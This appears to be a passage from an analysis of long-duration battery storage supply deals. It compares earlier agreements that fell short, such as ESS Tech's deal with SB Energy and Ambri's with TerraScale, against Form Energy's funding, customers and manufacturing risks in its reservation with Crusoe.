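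Energy Vault's original product stored energy by lifting heavy blocks and released it by lowering them. In October 2021 the company announced a 1.6 GWh agreement with DG Fuels, a developer of aviation fuel plants. Energy Vault has since moved away from its original idea, as Latitude Media notes, and now mostly builds lithium-ion projects. It is also building a campus for Crusoe's small data centers in Snyder, Texas.

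| Supplier and customer | Announced volume | Delivered | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS Tech and SB Energy | 2 GWh | Under 0.15 GWh by the end of 2024 | Production cost more than sales brought in |
| Ambri and TerraScale | At least 0.25 GWh | None known | Supplier went bankrupt before volume production |
| Energy Vault and DG Fuels | 1.6 GWh | None known | Supplier changed its business |

Three failures can't establish how often such agreements fail, particularly since the ones that went wrong are easier to remember. But in all three cases, the announced volume was a poor predictor of what the customer would receive. Each supplier signed for far more than it had ever produced, and no customer was unconditionally required to take the full amount.

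### Where Form's position differs

The clearest difference between Form and ESS is funding. Form has raised more than $2 billion in equity, while ESS raised roughly $300 million when it went public in 2021. As a public company, ESS also had to report its early production problems every quarter. Greg Reichow, a former Tesla manufacturing executive who is now an investor, told Latitude Media that markets "really punished" storage companies that listed before their business was growing steadily. Form may avoid some of that by postponing its listing, as long as its private funding lasts.

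Form's customers are stronger too. Crusoe has billions of dollars and several campuses under construction, whereas TerraScale had only a plan. Google has agreed to pay for Form's largest project through a regulated utility, which gives Form a reason to expand the factory whether or not Crusoe buys anything. If the Minnesota regulators reject that agreement, Form will lose much of this advantage.

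Form has a factory, which Ambri did not, but ESS was also shipping batteries from a partly automated plant when it got into trouble. ESS could not make its product for less than the selling price, and Form has not published the figures that would show whether it can. Like ESS, Form is changing its design while customers wait. Crusoe's agreement, like the older ones, is a reservation without named sites.

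If Form fell far behind, Crusoe would have trouble buying 100-hour batteries elsewhere. Early in 2026, Quidnet Energy had a 27.5 MWh demonstration project, and Noon Energy and Ore Energy were still running pilots. Lukas Karapin-Springorum of the research firm Sightline estimated that each of Form's 100-hour competitors had annual revenue below $10 million. Crusoe would more likely buy additional gas engines or lithium-ion batteries, which it can already get in large quantities.
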